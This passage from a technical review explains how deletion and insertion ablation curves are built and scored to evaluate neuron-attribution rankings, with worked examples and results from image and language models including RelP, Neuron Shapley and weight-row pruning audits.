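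Testing combinations would expose redundant units, but the number of runs grows quickly. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has about 103 million pairs of neurons. Testing pairs would not be enough for the six vowel-promoting neurons in Llama-3.1-8B either, since one of them could produce most of the effect alone. Random subsets take fewer runs. If a tester ablates each unit with probability $p$ and compares the average drop with and without $a$ in the ablated subset, $a$ gets a score of $p$ in the three-unit network, because removing it matters whenever $b$ is also removed. At $p = 0.5$, this equals its conductance of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues, who use random subsets to estimate single effects, treat this contribution as a bias and note that it shrinks as $p$ decreases. A tester who already has a ranking can instead remove units cumulatively in ranked order, which takes one run per step.

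## Deletion and insertion curves: how they are built and scored

Single-unit ablation restores each unit before removing the next. In a deletion curve, removed units stay out, so a backup that compensated for the loss of one unit is eventually removed too. An insertion curve starts with every unit ablated and restores them in ranked order.

Both curves come from work on pixels. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) altered pixels in three orders and found that the class score fell fastest on average when the highest-scoring pixels went first. *RISE* (2018) then reduced each curve to the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. With hidden units in place of pixels, the procedure is:

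1. Score every unit and sort the units from highest to lowest.
2. Choose an ablation value.
3. For the deletion curve, ablate the first block of $m$ units, run the network and record the output. Ablate the next block as well, and go on until no unit is left.
4. For the insertion curve, begin with all units ablated and restore the blocks in the same order.
5. Compute the area under each curve.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several random orders and compare the areas.

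Let $f(S)$ be the output when the units in $S$ keep their activations and all others have their ablation values. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ units and $T_k$ the top $k$, the two curves are

$$D(k) = f(N\setminus T_k), \qquad I(k) = f(T_k)$$

With blocks of one unit, the trapezoid rule gives the deletion area

$$A_D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D(k-1)+D(k)}{2}$$

and the same formula with $I$ gives the insertion area. Some studies report the area over the deletion curve instead, so that higher is better.

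The area under a deletion or insertion curve does not show the curve's shape. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a picture of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27. This can be read as 27% of the pixels having to be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird, but that reading is exact only if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that ran the pixel test on two image classifiers, the curve for integrated gradients fell fastest at first and then flattened, so users who care about the top few features could prefer a different method from users who want the whole ranking.

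Many papers call the two orders of ablation **MoRF** (most relevant first) and **LeRF** (least relevant first). A MoRF curve is a deletion curve. A LeRF curve is an insertion curve read from right to left, because ablating the $n-k$ least relevant units leaves the top $k$. The LeRF and insertion curves therefore have equal areas under them, provided that both use the same ablation value. *RISE* started its insertion test from a blurred image, so a LeRF test must also ablate by blurring to match its area.

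Researchers who study circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task, often report single points on these curves. **Faithfulness** is the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the set is ablated, and **circuit completeness** is the share that survives when the set itself is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{f(T_k)-f(\varnothing)}{f(N)-f(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{f(N\setminus T_k)-f(\varnothing)}{f(N)-f(\varnothing)}$$

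Faithfulness should be high and completeness low. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to remove 3.7 filters before a prediction changed. That number is also a reading from a deletion curve, taken along the horizontal axis.

### The order that wins one test can lose the other

In the network with three hidden units, $F = \min(1, a+b) + 0.3c$, units $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable, so the six possible orders reduce to three.

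| Order | Output during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Output during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1.3 | 2.65 |
| $c, a, b$ | 1.3, 1, 1, 0 | 2.65 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.25 |
| $a, c, b$ | 1.3, 1.3, 1, 0 | 2.95 | 0, 1, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.95 |
| Average of all orders | | 2.62 | | 2.62 |

Under redundancy, no single ranking is best for both tests. The order $a, c, b$ is the best possible for insertion and the worst possible for deletion. The tester has to remove both substitutes early to lower the output quickly, but can raise it quickly by restoring one substitute and then $c$, since the other substitute adds nothing. After two steps, the set $\{a, c\}$ has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.77, while $\{a, b\}$ has 0.77 and 0.23.

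Conductance gives the order $a, b, c$, which beats the random average on both curves, though only slightly on insertion. Gradient times activation and exact single ablation both put $c$ first and do worse than the random average on both curves, so a method could reproduce every single-unit effect exactly and still do worse than chance here. A rule that gives $a$ and $b$ equal scores can produce the best insertion order only by a lucky tie-break. Finding it otherwise requires rescoring the remaining units after each restoration.

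If the units' effects were additive, there would be no conflict. Each unit would contribute the same amount whenever it was inserted or removed, $D(k)+I(k)$ would equal $f(N)+f(\varnothing)$ at every step, and sorting by contribution would be best for both curves. The two areas would then sum to $3 \times 1.3 = 3.9$. In the table they sum to 4.9 or 5.9 because of redundancy. Units that work only in combination push the sum below the additive value. A tester who has both curves can compare their sum with the additive value without further runs, although redundancy and combination effects may partly cancel.

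Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found the same pattern in trained networks. One of their classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, has 500 neurons in its fourth hidden layer. They had to ablate about 250 of these to destroy its ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. A set of 100 could therefore score very well on faithfulness but poorly on completeness.

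They add two constructed cases. In the first, two neurons have identical outputs, and each is informative about the class. A method that scores neurons individually ranks both near the top, although either could replace both if the network's outgoing weights were adjusted. With fixed weights, removing one copy may still hurt performance, because the next layer receives half the signal. In the second case, the class is the exclusive-or of two on-off neurons, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is on. The two neurons together determine the class, but neither alone carries any information about it, so the same method ranks both last. As with AND and OR gates, single ablation would find the exclusive-or pair but may miss the duplicates.

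One way to handle the conflict is to combine the two areas, as Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) do in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* with a score called symmetric relevance gain. If we subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area in the example, $a, b, c$ gets 0.40, $c, a, b$ gets −0.40 and $a, c, b$ gets 0, which is also the average for random order. This score favours rankings that do reasonably well on both areas. The insertion curve is still the one to use for finding only the smallest sufficient set.

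### Choosing the ablation value

Zero, the mean and a resampled value can order the same units differently. Suppose a unit enters the output with weight $w$, its activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and damage is the squared change in the output. The expected damage from ablating it is then

$$\text{zero: } w^2(\sigma^2+\mu^2), \qquad \text{mean: } w^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{resampled: } 2w^2\sigma^2$$

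A unit whose activation is 10 on every input carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero may do more damage than removing any other unit. Replacing the activation with its mean or a value resampled from another input does no damage, because both are 10. For a unit whose activation varies, resampling does twice as much damage as using the mean, because it deletes the unit's information and also inserts information about some other input.

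Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, build their method on this distinction. Ablation can remove information that later layers need, or it can "spoof" those layers by making them treat the input as a different one, or as a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. Only the loss of information says how important the component was. They therefore replace the component $\mathcal{A}$ with the constant that does least harm:

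$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\ \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact model's output, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses for individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

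They tested this on GPT-2 small, using prompts whose last word is one of two names. They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much larger than single neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of the damage measured with the usual values was spoofing. The last two figures also roughly fit the factor of two in the formula above. The order of the components changed as well. The rank correlation with ablation by values from the same prompt with other names was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

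The faithfulness of a circuit depends just as much on the ablation value. Li and Janson ran a separate search for circuits of 1,000 connections under each ablation value. With optimal ablation, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with values from the altered prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that under zero ablation, the reduced model has to keep more components to perform well.

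Fitted constants can make a badly damaged model look intact. If every prompt in the test set had the same correct answer, the search could settle on constants that push the model towards that answer. Means over a narrow dataset carry some of this risk too.

In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama introduced a method for single neurons that takes less compute. Their paper, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, calls it **peak ablation**, and it sets a neuron to its most common value. They find this value by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. Some neurons have two peaks, and their mean lies between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes. They ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads in steps of 10%, using three random seeds. The table gives the accuracy after half of the neurons were ablated.

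| Ablation value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT (images) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ablated | 55.1% | 60.1% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled, best variant | 29.9% | 27.0% | 39.3% | 24.8% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, though by small margins. On ViT, the differences among peak, mean and zero ablation were within the noise. At 90% ablation the order in RoBERTa reversed, with 6.4% for peak, 10.5% for mean and 11.2% for zero. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, which is harsher than drawing them from ordinary inputs. Pochinkov and colleagues chose the neurons at random, so the experiment does not test any ranking. However, the random-order curve shifted by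 9 to 28 points depending on the ablation value, so areas under the curve are not comparable between studies that use different values.

Amjad and colleagues found that in small image classifiers, whether zero or the mean was the better ablation value varied with the layer, the training method and the order of ablation. It is therefore sensible to draw the curves with at least two values and check whether the methods rank in the same order.

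### Activations the network never met in training

Whatever replacement value is used, ablating a third of a network's units puts it in a state it did not encounter in training. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) raises this objection to pixel tests, whose altered images lie outside the training data, and it applies equally to hidden units. The output may fall because the ablated units carried needed information, or because the remaining layers are receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on. A method could therefore produce a steep deletion curve by finding units whose removal is disruptive. Resampling does not solve this, because although each unit gets a value it really takes, the combination of values comes from many different inputs.

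Comparing against a random order removes only part of the problem, because it matches the number of units removed but not how active they were. Zeroing a strongly active unit usually distorts the next layer more than zeroing a weakly active one, so one set of units can push the network further from its normal states than another set of the same size.

The objection is more serious because it affects some methods more than others. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that different ways of perturbing pixels lead to conflicting rankings of the methods. Blücher and colleagues trace the disagreement to how far an occlusion strategy takes the image outside the model's scope. They found that conditions that make MoRF curves informative make LeRF curves less so, and vice versa. With symmetric relevance gain, which uses both curves, the rankings were consistent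 across 40 occlusion strategies. That is good evidence for pixels, but the result may not carry over fully to hidden units, which have no natural equivalent of filling a hole with plausible background. A more drastic reply is to retrain the network after each removal so that it can adapt to the missing units.

### Layers, signs and block sizes

Amjad and colleagues also show how ranking neurons across layers can reverse a result. They scored each neuron by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the neuron is on reduces uncertainty about the class. For the two simpler datasets, they averaged their results over 50 networks per setting. In digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, they removed neurons in order of score across the whole network, lowest first. This did more damage than random removal, and much more in networks trained with dropout, which switches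 off random neurons during training. Taken at face value, this result means that neurons with high mutual information were unimportant or even harmful.

When they ranked each layer separately, the result reversed. Removing low scorers first generally did less damage than random removal, and removing high scorers first did more. Neurons in the second layer have higher scores but are largely redundant, while the first layer supplies general features that the rest of the network needs. Removing low scorers first under the global ranking had therefore removed almost only first-layer neurons. Amjad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. The layer-by-layer result held for ReLU networks, but it was weak or absent with sigmoid activations and with batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations.

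The same effect can inflate a method's score. If early layers are fragile, a ranking that merely favours early layers will beat a random order drawn from the whole network, even if its choice within each layer is no better than chance. A **layer-matched control** guards against this by comparing the removal of each ranked set with the removal of random sets that have the same number of units in each layer.

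Whether to sort by signed or absolute scores depends on the recorded output, and the wrong choice can make a good method look bad. If the curve tracks a class score, signed scores fit better, because units that lower the class score should be deleted last, since removing them raises it. If the curve tracks a distance from the original output, such as KL divergence, absolute scores fit better, because a change in either direction counts as damage.

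Removing units in larger blocks takes fewer runs but hides their order within each block. If a tester removes the three example units in a block of two and then a block of one, the deletion area is 1.75 for $a, b, c$ and 2.80 for both $c, a, b$ and $a, c, b$, so the curve no longer distinguishes the last two. In large networks, the bigger problem is at the start of the curve, because a first block of 1% of the units may already contain every unit that matters.

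### Curves on image models

Lundstrom and colleagues averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images of ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and set neurons to zero within one layer at a time. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest scorers first quickly destroyed accuracy, and removing the lowest first preserved it better than removing neurons in random order. In the dense layer just before the output, the order made hardly any difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there, as one might expect with so many classes. Averaging may also contribute, because a neuron that is vital for three classes and irrelevant to the other 997 gets a low average score.

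Their next experiment supports that reading. They averaged conductance over images of lemons only, and removing the top-scoring neurons from either layer then quickly ruined lemon recognition. When they removed the lowest scorers first in the convolutional layer, accuracy on lemons rose while accuracy on the median class fell below its random-order curve. The rise is harder to interpret, because a network that has kept mainly its lemon neurons may classify many other things as lemons, and accuracy on lemon images alone would not reveal this.

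Tests of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have also used convolutional channels as units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) treats each channel as one concept and gives it a relevance score. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, extended this to models that outline or locate objects. In "concept flipping" they set the most relevant channels to zero one by one, and in "concept insertion" they restored them to a layer of zeros. They ranked the channels separately for each of 100 random predictions and averaged the areas over several layers. The three LRP rules they compared differ in how they treat negative contributions: $z^+$ ignores them, $\gamma$ gives them less weight, and $\varepsilon$ keeps them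 and only stabilises the division. Each cell gives the flipping result, then the insertion result, and higher is better for both.

| Score | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-$z^+$ | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
| LRP-$\gamma$ | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP-$\varepsilon$ | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
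| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

On UNet and YOLOv6, the best rule for flipping is not the best rule for insertion. In YOLOv6, LRP-$\varepsilon$ ranks first on flipping but third on insertion, barely ahead of mean activation. Dreyer and colleagues observed that the gradient and LRP-$\varepsilon$ often produce the steepest change at first, while the other two LRP rules often do better after many channels are removed.

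Ranking channels by activation comes last or close to last in almost every case. This also counts against the strongest version of the out-of-distribution objection, which is that disruption alone determines these curves. If it did, zeroing the most active channels should have scored very well.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, build a ranking directly out of deletion curves. They estimate each filter's Shapley value by removing the filters in many random orders and averaging the fall in performance at that filter's step. For a random order $\pi$, in which $S_\pi^j$ is the set of filters still active just after $j$ has gone,

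$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(S_\pi^j\cup\{j\}) - f(S_\pi^j)\big]$$

Two shortcuts make this practical. The first is to stop following an order once the network's performance has collapsed. The second is to continue sampling only for filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut cut the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000.

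They then ranked all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 and replaced the top ones with their mean outputs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74% to 38% after 10 filters, to 8% after 20, and to chance level after 30. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The conductance ranking needed about twice as many filters to reach chance. Both counts are below half a percent of all filters, so the normalised areas would be almost identical despite this difference. For networks of this size, the number of units needed to reduce accuracy to a fixed level is more informative than the area.

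For the carousel class, ablating the top 10 filters reduced accuracy to 20% with Neuron Shapley and 64% with conductance. Ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8% and 40%. Neuron Shapley also beat a ranking by single ablation on the four classes shown, which is expected if some filters can compensate for others. Part of its lead over conductance comes from computing its scores with the same kind of measurement and the same ablation value as the test, whereas conductance measures change from a baseline image. More of the top 100 filters lie in early layers, so a layer-matched control would be a fairer comparison than 20 filters drawn from the whole network.

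Removing neurons with negative scores can also improve a network. In a network that classified gender from photographs, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. Average accuracy on that set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised average accuracy to 88.7% and required removing 105 filters, many more than with Neuron Shapley.

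Vision transformers have so far had a sparser test. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose one MLP neuron per layer. They work from the first layer to the last, each time adding the neuron that most increases a joint score for the whole path. The score scales the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values and accumulates gradients, but it multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients. With activations of 1 and 3 and constant slopes of 2 and 0, the score is $4 \times 2 = 8$, while zeroing both neurons would change the output by only 2. The score therefore doesn't measure the size of the path's effect, so the ablation results matter more.

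Zeroing the path lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points on three standard vision transformers and by 26.5 points on a fourth that had learned by reconstructing masked images. Zeroing paths chosen by an earlier gradient method lowered it by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the standard models and by 15.7 on the fourth. Zeroing paths of the most active neurons changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on the standard models and lowered it by 2.8 on the fourth. Since every method removes one neuron per layer, differences between layers cannot explain the gap. But this is a single point on a deletion curve, at 12 neurons in the 12-layer models, so it doesn't show how the methods compare further down their lists.

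Wang and colleagues also kept the top 1 to 50 neurons per layer and zeroed between 10% and 100% of the others at random. Accuracy was best with five neurons per layer and declined when they kept more, so this insertion-style curve rises and then falls. They conclude that most neurons are redundant or even harmful, but their selection method could also explain the decline. They selected the neurons separately for each image category. If they matched these neurons to the true category of the test image, the selection itself added information about the label, and keeping less specific neurons as well would have diluted that information.

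## Ablation-curve comparisons on language models

Two studies from 2026 supply most of the curves for language models. Arora and colleagues test the top of the ranking by keeping or ablating the few hundred neurons that score highest for one grammatical behaviour. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues delete up to 90% of a model's weight rows, starting from either end of the ranking, and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. Their results are most informative about the bottom of the ranking.

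### Subject-verb agreement with a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues use prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". Each prompt has a partner whose subject is switched between singular and plural, so the other verb form is correct. For each of four sentence templates, they score the units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs and test the ranking on 40 held-out pairs. The output is the correct verb form's logit (its score before the softmax) minus the wrong form's logit.

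They compute faithfulness and circuit completeness for increasingly large sets of top-ranked units, which traces an insertion curve and a deletion curve. They set ablated units to their means over the dataset and leave units of other kinds intact. Each neuron counts separately at each word position, so the pool is large. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or about 459,000 per position.

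They first compare two kinds of unit, scoring both with integrated gradients. Circuits of MLP neurons, taken before the down projection, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar faithfulness and completeness. The same held in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The down projection explains why. Each of the 4,096 output coordinates is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. If one neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, its outgoing weights spread that information over nearly all the coordinates, and a circuit of output coordinates has to keep most of them to preserve it. The reverse, where a signal sits in one coordinate and needs many neurons to produce it, is possible but should be less common. Only neurons have their own nonlinearity, which gives training a reason to align features with them rather than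 with output coordinates. The scores fit this account. Neuron scores have more extreme values, so a few neurons account for a large share of the effect. They are also spread fairly evenly across layers, whereas the top-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Changing the attribution method eliminated this difference.

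### What RelP changes in the gradient

RelP (relevance patching) is attribution patching with a different slope. Apart from the sign, the formula is the same:

$$\text{RelP}_j = \big(y_j(x^{\text{clean}})-y_j(x^{\text{noise}})\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{x^{\text{clean}}}$$

The subscript "rep" stands for a replacement model, which produces the same output as the original on this prompt but has simpler slopes. Arora and colleagues build it with four rules from layer-wise relevance propagation:

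- **Normalisation.** Each block divides the model's running state by its root mean square. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Activation function.** The SiLU function is $z\cdot\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant.
- **Attention.** RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the information that a head moves and not through its choice of where to look.
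- **Gates.** In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. RelP halves the gradient through this product.

RelP's rule for the activation function helps with saturation. SiLU has its minimum at $z=-1.28$, where the output is −0.28 and the true slope is 0, so gradient times input would attribute none of the output to that input. RelP instead uses a slope of $\sigma(-1.28)=0.22$, and $0.22\times(-1.28)$ recovers the −0.28. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero would use the same ratio.

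The half rule prevents double counting. Write the neuron's activation as $h=s\,g\,u$, with $s$ frozen and $g$ and $u$ the two factors. Gradient times input then gives

$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g}+u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}=s\,g\,u+s\,g\,u=2h$$

Each gated MLP on a route would double the route's score, so ten of them would multiply it by 1,024. Halving the gradient at each product restores the sum property without computing an integral.

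Because freezing holds attention patterns and the normalisation divisor fixed, a neuron's attribution score leaves out any effect the neuron has by changing them. The ablation test can expose such errors because it runs on the original model.

RelP reached near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness with about 200 neurons. It needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP also improved the curves for MLP outputs and for coordinates of the running state. It improved them slightly for SAE features of the MLP outputs, but not for SAE features of the running state. RelP still outperformed integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues scored units against zero instead of a contrasting prompt, and when they ablated units to zero instead of the mean.

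Any backups left out of the set would have worsened its completeness score, so the 200 neurons probably include most of the backups that matter for these templates. A smaller set might be enough for faithfulness alone.

It is less clear why RelP beat integrated gradients. With enough steps, integrated gradients gives the exact effect of patching one unit. But ten backward passes can't move hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time, so many must have moved together, and ten points sample the path only coarsely. RelP may have won because this approximation was poor, or because even exact single-unit effects are a poor guide to what a group of units does. Patching a few hundred neurons one at a time and drawing the ablation curve for the resulting ranking would distinguish between these explanations.

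### The same ranking on other behaviours

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to rank neurons for agreement at different points in the training of smaller Pythia models. They looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons, at the subject's position, that met two conditions. Replacing the neurons' activations with their means had to remove more than 50% of the preference for the correct verb, and replacing them with activations from the partner sentence had to move the preference more than 50% of the way towards that sentence's. In Pythia-1B, about 42 of the 131,072 MLP neurons were enough after 8,000 training steps, and about 21 were enough after 18,000.

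Yao and colleagues then built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in the fully trained model, which scored 78% on the first measure and 83% on the second. Its score on the first measure was between 67% and 86% for three other sentence templates and 73% for sentences from Wikipedia, so the circuit is not specific to the template that produced it. This result is weaker evidence for RelP's ranking than the earlier counts, because the head alone scores 67% and 68% on the two measures, some of the candidate neurons came from a different method, and they pruned the set by hand.

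In a second task, Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, RelP attributed at least 0.5% of the total logit under study to each of 257 neurons. Automatic descriptions suggested that one group of these neurons promotes capital cities. Rescaling only the group's highest-scoring neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. A single high-ranking neuron can therefore have a large effect, but this result doesn't show how many equally important neurons the ranking missed.

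Protein language models show similar sparsity. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used an integrated-gradients version of attribution patching to rank neurons on the task of predicting a hidden amino acid inside a repeated segment. Keeping the top 3% of neurons in each MLP layer of their circuit preserved most of its faithfulness. Because they kept the same share in every layer, the result tests the ranking within layers but not between them.

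### RelP on larger components

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and compared it with exact activation patching on 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The units were whole layer outputs at one word position, each scored by adding up the scores of its hidden dimensions. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the exact effects, for attribution patching and then RelP.

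| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Running state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.39 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.23 / 0.55 |

RelP's gains on MLP outputs are very large in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching misjudges the first MLP layer especially badly, and one error that large can greatly lower a Pearson correlation. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP is still ahead, but its correlation is only 0.55 to 0.62. These experiments didn't freeze the attention weights, so their version of RelP differs slightly from the one in the neuron study. They also don't test how well RelP ranks neurons, since a layer's total can be accurate when errors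 on its individual dimensions cancel.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and found that it matched ten-step integrated gradients on SAE features and did better on neurons. But it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, while roughly 100 features explained most of it. They followed an earlier study that, according to Arora and colleagues, treated coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. This choice probably explains much of why the count is so much higher than the 200 neurons in Llama.

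The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is sometimes a source of evidence for attribution methods in general, but its circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Its score for a ranking of the connections between them is

$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-\text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ keeps the top fraction $k$ of the connections. A perfect score is 0, and faithfulness above 1 counts as an error too. On Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average of 0.08 over five tasks for the best variant of RelP, 0.08 for plain attribution patching on connections, 0.10 for the better of two integrated-gradients versions and 0.74 for random order. The rounded task scores put attribution patching very slightly ahead, at 0.080 against 0.084. So RelP's clear advantage on neurons does not carry over to these larger components, and a good MIB score says little about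 how well a method ranks neurons.

### Deleting rows from either end of the ranking

Eswar and colleagues' audit ranks and deletes individual output rows of weight matrices. Deleting a row means setting it and its bias to zero, which zeroes one output dimension. They pool the rows of all attention and MLP matrices into a single ranking, with 1,376,256 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, and delete between 5% and 90% of them without retraining. Deleting the least relevant rows first (LeRF) should do little harm, and deleting the most relevant rows first (MoRF) should do a lot.

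The comparison covers seven rankings on five models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Three use attribution: a version of LRP for transformers, integrated gradients (IG) with 16 steps from a zero baseline, and a consensus that averages each row's rank under those two. Mean activation uses the average size of a row's output. Wanda, a pruning criterion, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and this ranking sums the products over the row. Magnitude uses the weights alone, and the last ranking is random. The scores come from 128 short passages of Wikipedia text.

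Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures the damage. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6. The gap is MoRF perplexity minus LeRF perplexity. The stability column gives the rank correlation between scores from 8 passages and scores from all 128.

| Ranking, Llama-3.1-8B | LeRF, 10% of rows | LeRF, 30% | MoRF, 30% | Gap, 30% | Stability |
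|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-IG consensus | 16.2 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |
| IG | 18.3 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| LRP | 219 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 0.994 |
| Wanda | 20,028 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 0.9998 |
| Random | 40,100 | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | – |
| Magnitude | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 976,135 | – |

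The attribution methods do much better when the lowest-ranked rows are deleted first (LeRF). With 30% of rows deleted, the consensus had the lowest perplexity on four of the five models, and IG was slightly better on Gemma-3-12B. Even so, a perplexity of 66 means the model is badly damaged. Average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 0.671 to 0.392 with the consensus, 0.383 with IG and 0.292 with LRP, compared with 0.316 for random deletion. With 10% of rows deleted, accuracy was still 0.584 with IG, but only 0.325 with LRP and 0.313 with random deletion.

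The lead also depends on the fraction of rows deleted. In Gemma-3-12B, deleting the lowest 10% of rows by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while deleting the lowest 10% by IG raised it to 57 and by LRP to 36. Deleting 20% destroyed the model when rows were ranked by Wanda or mean activation, but not when they were ranked by IG or LRP.

### What the gap measures

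Eswar and colleagues call the gap their validity metric, but it barely reflects the LeRF results. LRP's gap is 8.32 million whether its LeRF perplexity is 830 or 8. Wanda's gap is over 600,000, although deleting the rows it marks as least important destroys the model. In Qwen3-8B, magnitude's gap of 1.65 billion beats LRP's 37.4 million and IG's 26.8 million, even though magnitude's LeRF perplexity is 7.38 million.

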